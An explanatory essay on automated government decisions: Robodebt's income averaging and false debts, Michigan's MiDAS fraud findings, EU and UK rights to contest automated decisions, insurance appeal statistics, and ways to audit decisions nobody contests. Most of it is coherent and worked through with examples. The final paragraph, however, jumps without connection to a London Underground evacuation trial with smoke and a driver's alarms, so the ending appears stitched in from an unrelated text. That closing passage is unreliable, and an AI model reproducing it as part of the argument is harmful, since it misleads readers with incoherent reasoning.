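Australia's Department of Human Services had compared its benefit records with tax records since the 1990s. By the 2010s the comparison found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest. A compliance officer took part in each investigation, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017). If the claimant's pay records were missing, the officer could require the employer to supply them.

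In 2015 the department began to replace this process with what became known as Robodebt. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), an earlier investigation by the Ombudsman's office, describes the version that the department rolled out fully from September 2016. Software sent the letters and calculated the debts. The department stopped asking employers for records, so claimants had to find their own payslips, sometimes from several years earlier. Without the manual work, the department expected to make about 783,000 interventions in a year, some 39 times as many as before.

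If a claimant did not reply, or left gaps, the software took the income that the employer had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over the period of employment. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $100. A casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then has no shifts for 13 fortnights and correctly claims the full $500 each time. Her employer, who kept her on the books, reports $26,000 for the year, or $1,000 a fortnight on average. The software therefore concludes that she has received too much:

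13 × 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $5,850

She owes nothing. The department could also add a 10% recovery fee, which would bring the false debt to $6,435.

Averaging could also favour the claimant. If someone on this benefit earned nothing in one fortnight and $200 in the next, their second payment should have fallen by $50. Averaging their income to $100 a fortnight would miss that reduction. The method therefore did not always overstate debts, but it did when people moved in and out of work, as people who claim unemployment benefits often do.

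The EDPS recommends that a welfare system alert a person, and hand over the case if necessary, when an income record conflicts with what a claimant has declared. Robodebt instead treated the conflict as grounds for a debt unless the claimant could disprove it. The first letters left out the compliance helpline's number. Claimants who called the general lines waited a long time and often reached staff who did not know how the system worked. Many claimants did not realise that the software would average their income if they left gaps in their answers. If they ignored the letters, the department could send debt collectors and take their tax refunds.

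The department sent debt notices to 126,571 people through the new system in 2016. From November 2016 to January 2017, the Ombudsman's office received 241 complaints about these debts. This suggests that about two people complained to the Ombudsman for every 1,000 who received a notice, although the two periods only partly overlap.

The Ombudsman was the kind of expert overseer that one side of this dispute relies on. The investigation had access to the department's documents and staff, and it led to clearer letters and a fairer way of charging the recovery fee. But Glenn also concluded that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. He accepted the policy and examined how the department carried it out, so the investigation did not settle whether an average could be lawful proof of a debt.

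Claimants could challenge their debts at a tribunal, where one member ruled in March 2017 that the department could not establish a debt by averaging income alone. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous decisions of this kind. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and each one changed only one person's debt. The department went on averaging other people's income for another 32 months, until it announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely on this basis. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced all the averaged debts to zero.

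By then the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, as The New Daily (2023) reports. Mortgage Business puts the total unlawful debt, including unpaid debts, at $1.73 billion. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation.

A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended changes that would help both affected people and experts. People should have a clear path to review, and the department should not recover a disputed debt unless a law expressly allows it. The government should also let independent experts examine the rules in its software and consider creating a body to audit them. Tribunals should publish their important rulings, and senior officials should have a system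 for noticing them. That last change might have prevented the most harm, because one claimant's successful objection would have served as a warning about all the other debts.

The government accepted all 56 recommendations, by its own count, at least in principle, according to Services Australia, the department's successor.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a similar shortcut to accuse people of fraud. Its MiDAS software, in use from October 2013, compared benefit claims with the wages employers reported each quarter. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court set out the claimants' account of what followed.

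MiDAS could spread a quarter's pay evenly over its 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits for eight weeks would appear to have been earning $500 a week throughout. The system then sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire often went to an online account the person no longer had reason to check. If no answer arrived within ten days, the software made a finding of fraud, and no employee had to look at the case.

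In Michigan, the penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, on top of repaying them, so someone accused over $1,000 could owe $5,000 plus interest. The state could collect it from the person's wages and tax refunds. People had 30 days to appeal, but some learned of the finding only when the state took their money. The claimants, rather than an operator, bore the blame for the system's errors.

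The agency stopped making these findings by computer alone in 2015. After a lawsuit and pressure from legal clinics and a member of Congress, it reviewed 62,784 fraud cases, including those of people who had never appealed. The results, which it announced in August 2017, allow a rough comparison between the computer and its staff. The computer had decided 40,195 of the cases alone, and 85% of those findings were wrong. An employee had taken some part in the other 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. (Press reports often give an error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases.)

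Staff may therefore have prevented some false accusations, though the cases they handled may have been different from the start. Even when staff had handled a case, the claimant had a 44% chance of being innocent. In total, about 44,000 findings were wrong, and the agency refunded about $21 million. Claimants waited much longer for compensation. The Michigan Supreme Court confirmed in July 2022 that they could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that autumn, nine years after the software went into use.

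### What the law lets a person demand

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly consented, or when a law authorises the decision. In the first two cases, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. In the third, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, so a benefit claimant's rights depend largely on what the national parliament wrote.

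Because Article 22 covers only decisions made "solely" by a computer, a company may try to avoid it by dividing the work. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring agency, argued that it merely calculated scores and that the banks decided who got a loan. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. If a bank draws strongly on a score, calculating that score counts as an automated decision, and the agency has to comply with the article. Without this ruling, an applicant might have nobody to ask, because the agency would say it had not made the decision and the bank would not know how the score was calculated. The applicant still has to show that the bank relied heavily on the score, which may be hard from outside the bank.

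A second judgment, in February 2025, concerned what people can learn about such decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person could understand. A complicated formula is not enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may help. If a company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

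With an explanation of this kind, the casual worker with the false debt would have known that the department had spread her year's pay over 26 fortnights, and she could have used her payslips to disprove the debt.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even if a person made the final decision. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the article does not give the person affected a right to a new decision, and it sets no deadline for the explanation. The rules that define high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027, so few people are likely to benefit before then.

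In the United Kingdom, by contrast, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since February 2026 allowed organisations to make most significant decisions by computer alone, provided they tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive information, such as health records, remain under stricter limits. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't define how much involvement is meaningful, though it requires organisations to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on the point. If an employee approves every case in a few seconds, people could therefore still dispute whether the safeguards apply.

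The EU's Platform Work Directive is the most specific of these laws. It covers people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, and requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker is entitled to written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, can discuss it with a contact person at the platform and can ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform has to correct it or pay compensation. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

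| Law | Who has to respond | What the person can demand | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The organisation that makes the automated decision, including some scoring agencies | An explanation and, in many cases, human intervention and a chance to contest | One month, or three in complex cases |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the high-risk system | An explanation of the system's role and of the decision | None stated |
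| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | The organisation that makes the automated decision | Information, a chance to respond and contest, and human intervention | Normally one month, or three in complex cases |
| Platform Work Directive | The platform | An explanation, written reasons for serious decisions, and a review | Reasons by the day the decision takes effect; reply to a review request within two weeks |

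None of these provisions requires an organisation to suspend its decision while somebody reviews it. A courier whose account is closed may lose two weeks' income before the platform has to reply, and a person who waits three months for an answer under the GDPR may miss three rent payments. The royal commission's proposal to halt debt recovery during a dispute would protect people better. It would also give people who owe money a reason to dispute every debt, so it would be in an agency's own interest to answer quickly.

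### Who appeals

These rights help only people who use them, and American health insurance shows how few may. KFF, a health research organisation, found that in 2023 Medicare Advantage insurers, which cover mainly older people, refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed. In plans from the public insurance marketplaces, fewer than 1% of refused claims led to an appeal, and insurers reversed 44% of those. Human reviewers made many of these refusals, with or without software, so the figures cover appeals in general, not just appeals against automated decisions.

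Patients win about four-fifths of their appeals against Medicare Advantage refusals, but this may overstate the share of all refusals that were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Out of 1,000 refusals, patients appeal 117 and win about 96. If the other 883 refusals were all correct, the insurers were wrong in about 10% of cases. If those 883 were wrong as often as the ones that patients appealed, another 721 people went without treatment that their insurer should have approved. The appeal figures fit either possibility, so an insurer that cites its low appeal rate as proof of satisfied customers is assuming that the refusals patients didn't appeal were correct.

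In a 2023 survey of working-age adults by the Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation, fewer than half of those who thought they had received a wrong medical bill had challenged it. The most common reason for not challenging it was that they did not know they could, and younger people and those on low incomes gave this reason particularly often. People in these groups are also among the most likely to need benefits or to work for a delivery app. According to the EDPS, people also do not always know that a computer made a decision about them. If they think an official has carefully studied their case, they have less reason to object.

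An organisation that made objecting easier would need staff to respond. If one in five of the people in Robodebt's 783,000 planned interventions had asked for a proper investigation, the department would have had about 157,000 to do. At the old rate of 20,000 a year, that would have taken nearly eight years. The most natural conclusion is that the department should not have sent out accusations 39 times faster than it could check them, although supporters of expert oversight can blame such a backlog on letting anyone trigger a review.

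### Reviewing the decisions nobody contests

An agency can test whether its experts protect people well enough by thoroughly investigating a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed, including by calling employers. Michigan's review came close to this, but only after the state had taken people's money. If nearly all of these decisions are correct, the agency has good evidence that affected people appeal when they need to. A high error rate would show that both its overseers and its appeals process are failing.

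Experts and affected people may also find different errors. Suppose that 500 of an agency's 10,000 decisions are wrong and it has time to review 1,000. If it picks them at random, it will find about 50 errors. Now suppose that 20% of the people with wrong decisions object, as do 3% of those with correct ones. The agency finds 100 errors by reviewing the resulting 385 objections, and about 26 more by using its remaining time to review 615 other decisions at random. Reviewing objections is therefore a far more efficient way to find errors here, even though nearly three-quarters of the objections are unfounded. However, about 374 people who did not object still have wrong decisions.

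Those people depend on somebody looking for a common cause. If all 500 errors come from one bad rule, such as averaging, a handful of successful objections should be enough to reveal it, and the agency can correct every case at once. If the errors are unrelated, such as typing mistakes, each one has to be found separately, and it matters much more that every affected person can object.

A trial could measure both effects. An agency could send half the people it was about to cut off the usual letter. The other half would get a letter with the income figure for each fortnight, a phone number and a promise that payments would continue until an official had replied. The agency would then investigate a random sample from both groups, whether or not they had objected, and count the wrongful cuts, the days people went without money, the unfounded objections and the hours of staff time. If the new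 letter brought in thousands of objections but hardly any were justified, the agency would do better to spend the money on auditors. If it prevented many wrongful cuts that the auditors had missed, claimants would need a control of their own.

London Underground could run a similar trial in a training station, with volunteers on a train only partly alongside the platform and theatrical smoke. In some runs the driver would say nothing for four minutes, and in others would make an announcement to the whole train within 30 seconds. The volunteers would know they were in no danger, so the trial could not show how many passengers would stay on board in a real emergency. But it could show whether a driver with seven alarms sounding in the cab manages to make the announcement.
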